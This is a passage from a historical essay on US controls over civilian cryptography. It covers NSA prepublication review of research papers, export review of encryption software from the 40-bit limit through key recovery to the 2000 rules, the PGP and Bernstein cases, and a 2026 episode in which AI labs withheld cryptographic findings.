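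Hellman thought the policy was mistaken even on security grounds. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could break only about 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted, and argued that other countries could build secure systems anyway. As the most computerised country, the United States had the most to lose from weak civilian ciphers. In June 1981, a study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly criticised policy that assumed national security and civilian cryptography were in conflict.

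The public could not weigh these arguments properly because Inman's evidence was secret. He told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea the outside researchers had produced, usually years earlier, but nobody without a security clearance could check this.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They also included George Davida, who had received a secrecy order that helped start the controversy. The first chairman, Werner Baum, had protested against that order as chancellor of Davida's university.

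The members had no security clearances, so the NSA's lawyer suggested that they provisionally assume that open research could harm national security. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without committing to recommend one. The House committee complained that by mid-September the public members still had not received the Justice Department's opinion on whether such restraints were legal, although Inman had been arguing against that opinion since 1978.

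The group first considered compulsory review of every paper on cryptography, with the NSA deciding what counted as cryptography. The group rejected this, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. A September 1980 draft kept some compulsion. If an author and the NSA disagreed, a committee would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to stop publication.

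The final plan was wholly voluntary. Denning (1981) presented it to computer scientists in a professional journal, in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and had to explain its reasons as far as feasible. It was supposed to reply promptly, but Wallerstein's account mentions no fixed deadline.

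An author who disagreed with the NSA could ask for a second opinion from a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could also publish anyway. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the agency's requests, and the plan contained no penalty for refusing.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were needed.

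### What the review changed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure. It found security problems in only two, and Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The field consisted of a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was seeing a good share of the work. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the procedure was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes, and had had no apparent long-term chilling effect on research.

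These figures cannot include papers that authors decided not to write or submit. Before the group's plan existed, the NSA had sometimes persuaded people not to publish. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee of three such cases in three years. In one, he had sent the agency his 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He asked for a reply in about two weeks, but it was three months before an official called to ask him not to publish, because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to cooperate but wanted a decent reason. The new plan at least promised authors an explanation and an appeal.

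The NSA was also dissatisfied. It disliked having journals review papers while it was reviewing them, and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might still be published. A voluntary system does little to stop an author who wants credit for a great discovery from publishing it.

### Why authors complied

Nobody seems to have asked the authors systematically why they took part. One likely reason is that review was little trouble, since the NSA read a paper while the journal's referees were reading it anyway and rarely asked for changes. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the agency when it sent them to other experts for comment. Some authors, like Deavours, also did not want to accidentally harm their country.

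The threat of legislation probably mattered too, at least in getting the group to agree on a plan. Inman had talked openly about new powers. In May 1980 a House bill, H.R. 7331, proposed letting the Secretary of Defense ban publication of specified information about anything on the Munitions List, including ciphers. The bill had made little progress by September, but universities had good reason to prefer a system they could help design. A Pentagon contractor's report from January 1980 had recommended using such pressure deliberately, by telling university researchers that the government might enforce the export rules more strictly if voluntary limits on sharing sensitive technology failed.

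For someone who only wanted to publish a paper, secrecy orders were a weaker threat than the vague export rules, which could apply without any patent application. Inman said that the NSA would not have sought a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in a journal. By March 1980 the agency had only seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The government also had reason to avoid a court case over the export rules, because its own lawyers had advised that they were partly unconstitutional. Voluntary review let both researchers and the government avoid the risk of going to court.

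### Withheld discoveries in 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). This was close to the blockbuster discovery the NSA had feared. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) reported that the companies and the administration had coordinated their public statements.

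Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The difference suggests that the companies withhold a discovery when it endangers working systems, much as security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until people can fix it.

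In the 1980s the NSA was partly trying to stop foreign governments from improving their ciphers. In 2026 the government and the companies both want to replace vulnerable American systems before anyone attacks them, so the companies' cooperation is easier to understand. Both plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards without those weaknesses.

The companies' statement mentions no legal order. But Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with the government, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to pull two of its models six months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether that influenced its decision, or what the government asked the companies to leave out. The companies also said that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research, and that slowing American work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right,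 withholding the methods will protect vulnerable systems only until another laboratory finds the same weaknesses.

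## Export review of encryption products, 1992 to today

A software company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad had to let the NSA examine it, although a professor could decline to send the agency a paper on ciphers. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. The State Department ran most of the export reviews under arms export law until the end of 1996, and the Commerce Department has run them since.

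Companies disliked having a product on the State Department's Munitions List. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials could take as long as they needed over a licence, refuse it on very general grounds, and never have to defend the refusal in court. Sometimes they could not explain the refusal because the reasons were classified. For products on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, officials had to decide within 120 days, and the government reviewed each product only once. A company could ask the State Department to rule that its product belonged on the Commerce list.

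*Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, an essay by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, reports that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence. The department could still block an export that the NSA accepted. It once delayed an American bank's export of encryption to a branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

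### The 40-bit bargain of 1992

On 17 July 1992 the administration of the first President Bush agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software could move to the Commerce list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys no longer than 40 bits. Reason's *Code Words* reported that the NSA approved the two ciphers, which RSA Data Security, a California company, licensed to software makers. A bill in Congress to free all commercially available encryption had pushed the agency to compromise. Industry officials could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for further concessions.

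To qualify, a company had to encrypt test data with its product and return the correct result. The State Department supplied the data and a random key. The product also had to stop users from altering the cipher or the key length, and it could not run the same data through both ciphers.

When the Commerce Department took over this fast track in 1996, it promised an answer within seven working days. Other mass-market encryption software got a 15-working-day review, and the company submitted brochures, specifications and other documents instead of a test result.

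The seven-day review could be quick because the agreement had already fixed how strong the encryption could be, so reviewers only had to check that the company had built what it said it had. In exchange for the quick review, customers got weak protection. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, quoted a critic who said that 40-bit keys would "promulgate a false sense of security". The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The State Department had published the detailed terms only in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

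### How long a search took

A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, set about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try them against a message protected by 40-bit RC4. He found the key in eight days, after searching a little more than half the possibilities. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken:

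2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

DES, the government's standard cipher, uses a 56-bit key, which has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. The student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. Finishing in 15 days would have required 65,536 of the computers, at a cost of $5.4 billion.

Purpose-built machines were far cheaper for searching for keys. Participants in the government's 1976 workshop on DES had discussed what one might cost, and chips had improved greatly since. By the mid-1990s, a 40-bit key could not reliably keep out a determined student, while a 56-bit key kept out nearly everyone except a well-funded government. The NSA presumably cared about the difference because it wanted to read many messages, and even a fast machine can search for only a limited number of 56-bit keys.

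### Bargaining before the application

A product with stronger encryption needed an individual review, and most of the bargaining took place before the company applied. The NSA offered to discuss designs early and to sign confidentiality agreements. It reasonably refused to promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet, since the strength of encryption can depend on how programmers implement it. Once the two sides had agreed on the changes, the formal application took only a few weeks.

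This practice led to a dispute over the statistics. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, and did so within days or weeks. Companies answered that they did not apply when the NSA had told them to expect a refusal, and that the official figures left out the time they spent negotiating changes. Both accounts can be true, and if the companies most likely to be refused did not apply, the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the review was.

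Some delays were hard to explain. One company sought approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts said approval would be a formality, but the company was still waiting after more than a year.

The rules also affected products that the NSA never examined. Officials claimed control over software with no encryption if it had an interface through which customers could add it. One large vendor sold its main product as modules that customers assembled. It found no practical way to make a version that would pass review, so it gave its American customers much weaker encryption than it otherwise would have.

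Netscape limited the free download of its web browser to encryption weak enough to export, because people abroad could download it too. It also sold a boxed version in the United States with keys of up to 128 bits, but far more Americans used the download. Although the law did not limit encryption within the United States, the export rules therefore weakened much of the encryption Americans used. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products in the United States.

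### Lotus Notes

Companies used Lotus Notes to share documents and mail, and few would have trusted it with their business without encryption. Corporate buyers abroad considered 40-bit keys weak, but the government would not ordinarily let Lotus export the program with 64-bit keys. In 1996 Lotus released an export edition that used 64-bit keys and still satisfied the NSA.

The program encrypted each message with a 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the message. Only the NSA had the matching private key, so only it could recover the 24 bits. It then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, the same number as for any other exported product. Everyone else had to search for all 64, which meant trying 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys. At the speed of the MIT student's computer, the NSA's search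 would have taken at most 15 days and anyone else's about 700,000 years.

The export edition protected foreign customers well against competitors and criminals, but no better than before against the American government. The NSA could read a message it had intercepted without help from the customer or Lotus. The design had a serious weakness, because anyone who stole the NSA's private key could have read intercepted messages from every customer of the export edition in the same way.

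Lotus had a strong commercial reason to accept. Its marketing data showed that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, the program usually spread to everyone else there. Businesses that have built their work around one such program rarely switch, so Lotus might never have won back the customers it lost while waiting for better terms.

### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

On 1 October 1996 the Clinton administration offered the whole industry a similar trade. Executive Order 13026, signed on 15 November, moved all encryption products to the Commerce list except those designed for military use. Commerce issued the new rules on 30 December.

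Encryption exporters did not get all the usual advantages of that list. For most dual-use goods, officials had to consider whether foreign firms sold something equivalent, but the order exempted encryption from this requirement. As Grimmett notes, the order also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports. This gave police and prosecutors, who wanted to read suspects' messages, a say alongside the NSA.

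Key recovery lets a third party supply the key to encrypted data, so that a government with legal authority can read the data. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), a company could export key-recovery products with keys of any length after a single review. It could also export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998, but only if it promised to develop or market key-recovery products.

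Senior managers had to make the promise in a letter with benchmarks and milestones. Permission lasted six months, and each renewal depended on a progress report. Officials would look for evidence of "good faith efforts", such as the scale of the company's research on key recovery and its marketing plans.

The rules were stricter still for recovery agents, the third parties who would hold the keys. An agent had to give Commerce the name, birth date and Social Security number of everyone with access to the keys. Each of them needed either a government security clearance or both a clean criminal record and good credit. The agent had to produce a key within two hours of a lawful government request. The product could not encrypt anything until its key was recoverable.

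These conditions went well beyond examining a product, because Commerce used permission to export it to influence what the company designed next. Commerce also had to judge whether the company's promises were sincere. A firm could meet every milestone and still find no buyers for encryption that a government could open. Another could do only enough to appear compliant for two years while it sold 56-bit products, and Commerce could not easily have told the two apart from their progress reports.

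The administration stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery when the two years ended. Vice President Gore announced the change in September 1998. A rule of 31 December let companies export 56-bit products after one review, without a key recovery plan, to every country except seven that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Companies that already had plans did not have to renew them.

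The 1998 rule also allowed stronger encryption for selected customers. American companies could send products with keys of any length to their own subsidiaries almost anywhere. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* lists the other groups, which included insurers, health organisations and online merchants in approved countries. The rule excluded drug manufacturers from the health category and foreign merchants that sold arms from the merchant category. Exporters now had to classify their customers as well as their products, which made it harder to sell the same software to every customer.

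### One review for any key length

The rule of 14 January 2000 removed most of these distinctions. After a one-time technical review by the government, a company could export encryption products of any key length to any private customer outside the seven countries. It could also sell a product to foreign governments if Commerce classed it as "retail", which meant roughly that the product was widely available and users could not easily change its encryption. Sales of other products to governments still needed a licence.

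The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) required the company to describe every cipher and key length, what the product did to data before and after encrypting it, and how the design kept users from changing the encryption. The company also had to send brochures or specifications, including source code for the encryption where applicable. Source code, the readable text that programmers write, shows how a product works far more clearly than the finished program does. A company that wanted to export source code had to include the parts that handled encryption and keys.

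The company sent a copy of everything to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. Under the 1996 rule, companies had sent the copy for a 15-day review to a post office box in nearby Annapolis Junction.

A company could start shipping to private customers thirty days after Commerce received its complete request, unless it had heard otherwise. Under the State Department, a company that received no answer had been unable to export. Commerce said the review was meant to classify products, not to delay or deny sales, and a company that disagreed with its classification could appeal. To lengthen the keys in a product that had already passed, a company needed only a letter from one of its officials certifying that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

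However, the countdown to the deadline began only once the request was complete. Commerce could also suspend the right to export if a company had not supplied extra information or if the review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion".

The government originally wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to help it monitor and influence what companies sold. With the 2000 rule, it largely gave up on delay but kept the monitoring. A technical file on each new product is still useful to an agency that reads foreign communications, even if the agency can no longer insist on a weak product. In June 2002 Commerce extended the same 30-day review to mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. After review, these products needed neither a licence nor sales reports for most destinations.

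### Workload, delay and cost

The Department of Commerce received 915 requests for technical review in fiscal 2002, covering 1,538 products, according to its *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003). The year before, it received 890 requests covering 1,405 products. Both totals work out to between three and four requests per working day. Nearly three quarters of the products reviewed in 2002 counted as retail.

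As more products qualified for the one-time review, fewer exports needed an individual licence. The table's figures for 1998 come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, those for 1999 from the Bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), and those for 2002 from the later Commerce report.

| Fiscal year | Licence applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Value of approved exports |
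|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,753 | 1,575 | 13 | 165 | about $2 billion |
| 1999 | 1,749 | 1,517 | 20 | 212 | about $3.7 billion |
| 2002 | 529 | 391 | 11 | 127 | $28.2 million |

Licence applications fell by 70 per cent between 1999 and 2002, and the value of licensed exports fell by more than 99 per cent. Many of the applications that Commerce returned in 2002 were for exports that did not need a licence. Commerce denied about 1 per cent of applications in the first two years and 2 per cent in 2002, but these rates, like the State Department's, leave out companies that never applied.

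Lawyers who had taken products through export review told eWeek (*Crypto Headache*, 2001) that it took at least a month and more often three or four. Legal fees often came to $10,000 per product. At that rate, fees for all the products reviewed in 2002 would have totaled about $15 million, a small sum for the industry as a whole. A $10,000 fee would have mattered more to a small firm with one product, and the total leaves out sales lost during the wait.

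The NSA may not have been the main cause of the delay. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told eWeek that the agency was reviewing products quickly. Kenneth Bass, a lawyer otherwise very critical of the controls, agreed and said that Commerce did most of the processing. Incomplete applications probably explain part of the gap between the promised 30 days and the three or four months that lawyers described.

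The effect of the reviews is much harder to judge. Commerce, assessing its own programme, concluded in its report that the controls were likely to serve their purpose. Its figures do not show what the NSA learned from the files or whether any review led a company to change a product. The report records $230,000 in fines in fiscal 2002 for export violations involving encryption, a small amount that could mean either good compliance or weak enforcement.

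### What the rules require today

Companies now export most encryption products without prior review. A rule in the Federal Register (2010) let manufacturers classify their own less sensitive products if they listed them in an annual report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since stopped requiring review of mass-market encryption chips and software toolkits, according to the law firm WSGR. Resellers can generally rely on the manufacturer's classification, as BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017) explain.

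The products that still need a classification request include certain network equipment, unpublished source code, and products designed or customised for government customers. It is sensible to keep these under review, because a large router carries many people's messages and the NSA wants to read foreign governments' messages. For some other products that need a request, BIS says the company can ship to a list of favoured countries as soon as it files, but must wait 30 days before shipping elsewhere.

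The NSA still receives exporters' filings. Under the 2019 edition of the rule, reproduced by LegalFix, the coordinator at Fort Meade reviews all classification requests and reports. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, shows that annual self-classification reports also go there. Exporters of the more sensitive products must report their sales twice a year, by 1 February and 1 August. Wong (2024), an export adviser at a law firm, notes that they e-mail these reports to both BIS and the NSA.

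Published source code gets much lighter treatment. The 2000 rule let people post encryption code on the internet without review if they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products built on it. They only had to send Commerce the internet address or a copy by the time they posted it. Posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. Commerce received 242 notices of published code in fiscal 2002. Perry Metzger, whose company developed open-source software, told eWeek that the company sent a standard notice and shipped without waiting for a reply. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for published code that uses standard cryptography.

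A company must therefore submit secret encryption code for review before exporting it, but not code it has made public. The rule makes some sense, because the NSA can read published code itself and export licensing cannot undo the release of code that anyone has been free to copy. But a company can also avoid the review by publishing its code, which makes it available to the people the controls were meant to keep it from.

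## How companies, researchers and courts loosened the encryption controls

In 1992 an ordinary software company could freely export encryption software with keys of up to 40 bits. By 2000 it could export software with keys of any length after one review. Companies, programmers, members of Congress and three men who went to court helped bring about this change. Officials resisted it, and they had good reasons to do so.

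### What officials were protecting

The NSA can easily read a foreign message only if the sender has encrypted it weakly or not at all. In the mid-1990s American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software. Limiting American exports to weak encryption therefore kept a lot of foreign traffic readable. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography abroad. It also pointed out that few Americans used encryption, although they could legally use any strength, so part of the delay abroad probably came from lack of interest.

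Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read fewer and fewer messages in the long run, but they wanted to delay that loss. Export controls could serve that purpose even if some people already had good ciphers. It is hard to say how many years the officials gained, because nobody can know how fast foreign companies would have adopted encryption without the controls.

The FBI had a separate worry, that encryption would prevent it from understanding criminals' calls even when a judge had approved a wiretap. *The U.S. Encryption Export Policy* (Dinh, 1998), a law-journal defence of the controls, cites the bureau's count of cases in which encryption had frustrated such surveillance, which rose from 5 to 12 between 1995 and 1996. Twelve cases is not many for a national police force, but the bureau was looking ahead to a time when every telephone and computer might encrypt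 automatically.

The government's solution was key recovery, which would let police open encrypted data. Officials conceded that some criminals would write their own encryption, but argued that those criminals would still have to deal with banks and airlines. They also noted that criminals had kept using telephones through decades of wiretapping because telephones were convenient. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the debate in Congress, sets out this argument and the replies to it. The point about telephones was a good one, but the plan depended on ordinary companies buying key-recovery products first, and a foreign company had little reason to choose one that American police could open. A group of cryptographers also warned that key recovery would give thieves a new way to get at the data.

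### The cost of two versions and the lost sales

A company that wanted to give Americans strong encryption and still sell abroad had to make two versions of its product, with weaker encryption in the export version. Writing the second version cost relatively little. The National Research Council found that most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining both. This was a lot of extra work for a program that ran on 50 kinds of computer. Many companies sold the weaker version everywhere instead.

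Industry groups' estimates of the sales they were losing varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses for 1993. That same year, the Business Software Alliance said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project expected that by 2000 the controls would put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion a year in encryption products, and another $30 billion to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them. In 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the whole economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, including the effects of slower growth and savings that businesses would miss.

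The estimates differ so much because a lost sale is hard to define. A foreign bank that never asks an American company to bid may be avoiding the export rules, or it may think American software too expensive. If a customer rejects a $1 million office system because its encryption is weak, the loss could be $1 million or only the small part of the price that the encryption accounts for. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It defended only a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow. That minimum is the only one of these figures that deserves much trust. It was a tiny part of an industry with sales of about $193 billion, but the Software Publishers Association said one firm had lost a third of its revenue because of the controls.

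Individual companies were often afraid to complain, and some spoke to the Council only in confidence because they thought public criticism might hurt their next licence application. A coalition made it easier to speak up. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy, whose members included Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association. Complaints could bring small improvements even without a change in the rules. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, a lawyer's guide from about 1997, reviews that should have taken 15 days were taking up to four times as long. They sped up somewhat after what the guide calls a howl of protest.

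### Counting foreign products

Industry's favourite argument was foreign availability, the claim that a control fails, or harms only domestic firms, when people can get equivalent technology abroad. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, kept a running survey of encryption products to support this. In 1997 the survey listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption.

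These surveys established that foreign products existed but provided little evidence of whether they were any good. The National Research Council examined the 1990s survey material and found that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for every product on its list but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Even the brochures revealed serious flaws. According to one British manual, keys could be a single character long. An example in another foreign product's manual had a user named Bill choosing "billbum" as his key. The Council did not think American security products were better on average. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

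More importantly, most of the foreign products only encrypted data. People use encryption far more when it is built into a program they already have, such as a word processor, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software that included encryption. The same study, as Grimmett reports, found that the controls had limited the market share of American security software in 14 countries and had little or no effect in 7 others. On this evidence, officials were right in 1996 that foreign products had not yet made the controls pointless. Companies worried that foreign competitors might fill the gap in the next few years and win customers who would be hard to get back.

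If strict controls had driven those customers to foreign suppliers, the NSA would also have suffered, because it would have learned less about the encryption they used. The agency learned how American products worked from export reviews, but foreign companies had no duty to explain theirs. This was a strong argument for easier terms, even for people who thought the NSA's work was important.

Some companies looked for legal ways to develop encryption abroad. An American firm could sell the source code of a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would then add encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund its scientists' work on new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the company could easily export from California.

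### What the National Research Council recommended

In a 1996 report, the National Research Council gave each side part of what it wanted. It said that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and, on balance, good, because encryption protects companies from spies and power grids from saboteurs. It recommended that the controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Tech Monitor reported at the time that the Council wanted products using 56-bit DES to be easy to export at once, with the limit rising as technology improved. The Council also advised the government to experiment with key recovery but not to promote it aggressively.

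Officials had often suggested that people without security clearances could not judge the controls properly. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearances, and they concluded that the secret material mattered for particular operations but was not essential to the general debate. This made it much harder for officials to dismiss critics as uninformed.

The administration took only part of the Council's advice. It allowed 56-bit exports from the end of 1996 but made companies promise to develop key recovery in return, which was close to the aggressive promotion the Council had advised against.

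### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and warned users not to take it abroad. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where anyone in the world could copy it. In 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation for breaking export laws. The Justice Department dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure e-mail.

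The investigation looked absurd to many programmers, since no prosecution could bring the copies back. The National Research Council explained the reasoning behind it by noting that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not harm the NSA, but 20 million might. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so officials who worried about a program's popularity could use only the general ban on unlicensed exports. The government did not win a conviction or stop the program from spreading, although the years of uncertainty may have discouraged other programmers.

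Printed books were a larger gap in the rules. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a popular textbook, included working source code for several ciphers, and American buyers could also get the code on a floppy disk. When an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export both, it allowed the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could simply type in the code from the book.

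Officials argued that typing in a long program takes time and introduces mistakes, and that export controls work by putting many small obstacles in an adversary's way. They also feared that approving the disk would make it hard to refuse other software. But a company with money and patience could overcome this obstacle. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had developed its own 128-bit version of PGP from specifications in a book by Zimmermann. Network Associates gave the Swiss firm no technical help, and a Dutch company sold the product under the PGP name. The software had no key recovery and could not have been legally exported from the United States in electronic form.

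A company with a well-known product could therefore sell strong encryption abroad without asking for a licence or giving the government a technical file. The product was better evidence of foreign availability than any survey, because it had a reputation and paying customers.

### The machine that broke a 56-bit key

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, showed that 56-bit keys were no longer safe. It had built a special-purpose computer, for less than $250,000, that could try about 90 billion DES keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. Trying them all would have taken:

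2⁵⁶ ÷ 90 billion ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

The machine cost about three times as much as the graphics computer an MIT student had used to break a 40-bit key in 1996, but it was roughly 100,000 times as fast. In January 1999, it and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the internet together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The Congressional Research Service combines these two events and dates both to July 1998.

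In September 1998, two months after the first test, the administration agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Officials had been discussing easier rules with industry since at least that March, so the decision cannot simply be credited to the machine. Its larger effect was to make the new limit look out of date from the start. Companies could now say that the government was offering them encryption that a private group had broken for the price of a house, an argument customers could follow without understanding cryptography.

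### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced seven encryption bills in 1997 and 1998, and none became law. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, sponsored by Representative Bob Goodlatte, would have relaxed the export controls. Five House committees considered it, and the two responsible for defence and intelligence rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls.

In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into encryption sold within the United States, where sales had never been limited. No one in the administration had gone that far in public. The House Intelligence Committee then added a similar requirement to Goodlatte's bill. Vice President Gore said that Freeh had not been speaking for the administration, but the episode gave people who didn't export anything a reason to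 care about the bill.

Goodlatte tried again in February 1999 with H.R. 850, a new version of the SAFE Act. It started with 204 co-sponsors and eventually had 258 of the House's 435 members. Most of the leaders of both parties supported it. In the Senate, John McCain introduced the PROTECT Act (S. 798). It would have freed products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls immediately, and products using the government's planned new cipher standard, with keys of at least 128 bits, from 2002. The administration had generally liked McCain's 1997 bill, which was built around key recovery, but it opposed this one.

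The same split between committees recurred in the House. The House Judiciary Committee also approved H.R. 850 but did not deal with exports. The table is based on Grimmett's account of the texts.

| Version | One-time review | When officials could refuse an export |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 850 as introduced | 15 days | Evidence of military or terrorist use; embargoed countries |
| House Commerce Committee | 30 working days | Also harm to national security, organised crime or the sexual exploitation of minors |
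| House International Relations Committee | 30 working days | Also drug smuggling, weapons of mass destruction or the sexual exploitation of minors |
| House Armed Services Committee | No fixed length | Whenever the President found an export contrary to national security, with no appeal to the courts |
| House Intelligence Committee | Up to 45 days | Same as Armed Services |
| S. 798 | 15 working days | Evidence of military or terrorist use; threats to national security |

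Every version of Goodlatte's bill kept a government review before export, including the one industry liked best. Under his original text, reviewers would only have checked that a product worked as its maker described. Companies would accept showing the NSA their products, but they objected to waiting without a deadline and to officials being able to refuse a licence for almost any reason. An earlier Senate bill by Conrad Burns would have replaced the review with a report sent within 30 days after export, but the 1999 bills did not include this.

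By 23 July 1999 all five versions of H.R. 850 were with the House Rules Committee, which had to choose one for a vote but never did. In September the administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption of any key length after a technical review.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Courts almost never reviewed export decisions. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that a would-be exporter's only real way into court was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right. Three people did so, all relying on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

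Philip Karn sued over the floppy disk, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington dismissed the case. Richey held that the law did not let courts review what the government put on the Munitions List. He rejected the free speech claim because officials were controlling the disk for what it could do in a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The rule therefore had to pass only a fairly easy test, which required it to serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than necessary.

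Karn argued that people abroad could already get the same ciphers, an argument that was very useful to industry in Congress. It failed in court because Richey treated it as a disagreement about foreign policy, which was not for a court to decide. Karn later asked the Commerce Department for a licence, was refused, and returned to court. The court ordered a hearing on whether the disk was more useful than the book to someone who wanted working encryption, but Grimmett records no decision on it.

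Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a one-way hash function into a cipher. A one-way hash function condenses data into a short string from which the data cannot practically be recovered. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction made no sense. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish his academic paper, his source code and his instructions in plain English. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

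The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times in 1996 and 1997, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where two of the three judges agreed with her on 6 May 1999 (*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

The judges first considered whether source code is speech. They reasoned that programmers write it for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. Cryptographers use it to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that makes scientists get a licence before publishing such ideas is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

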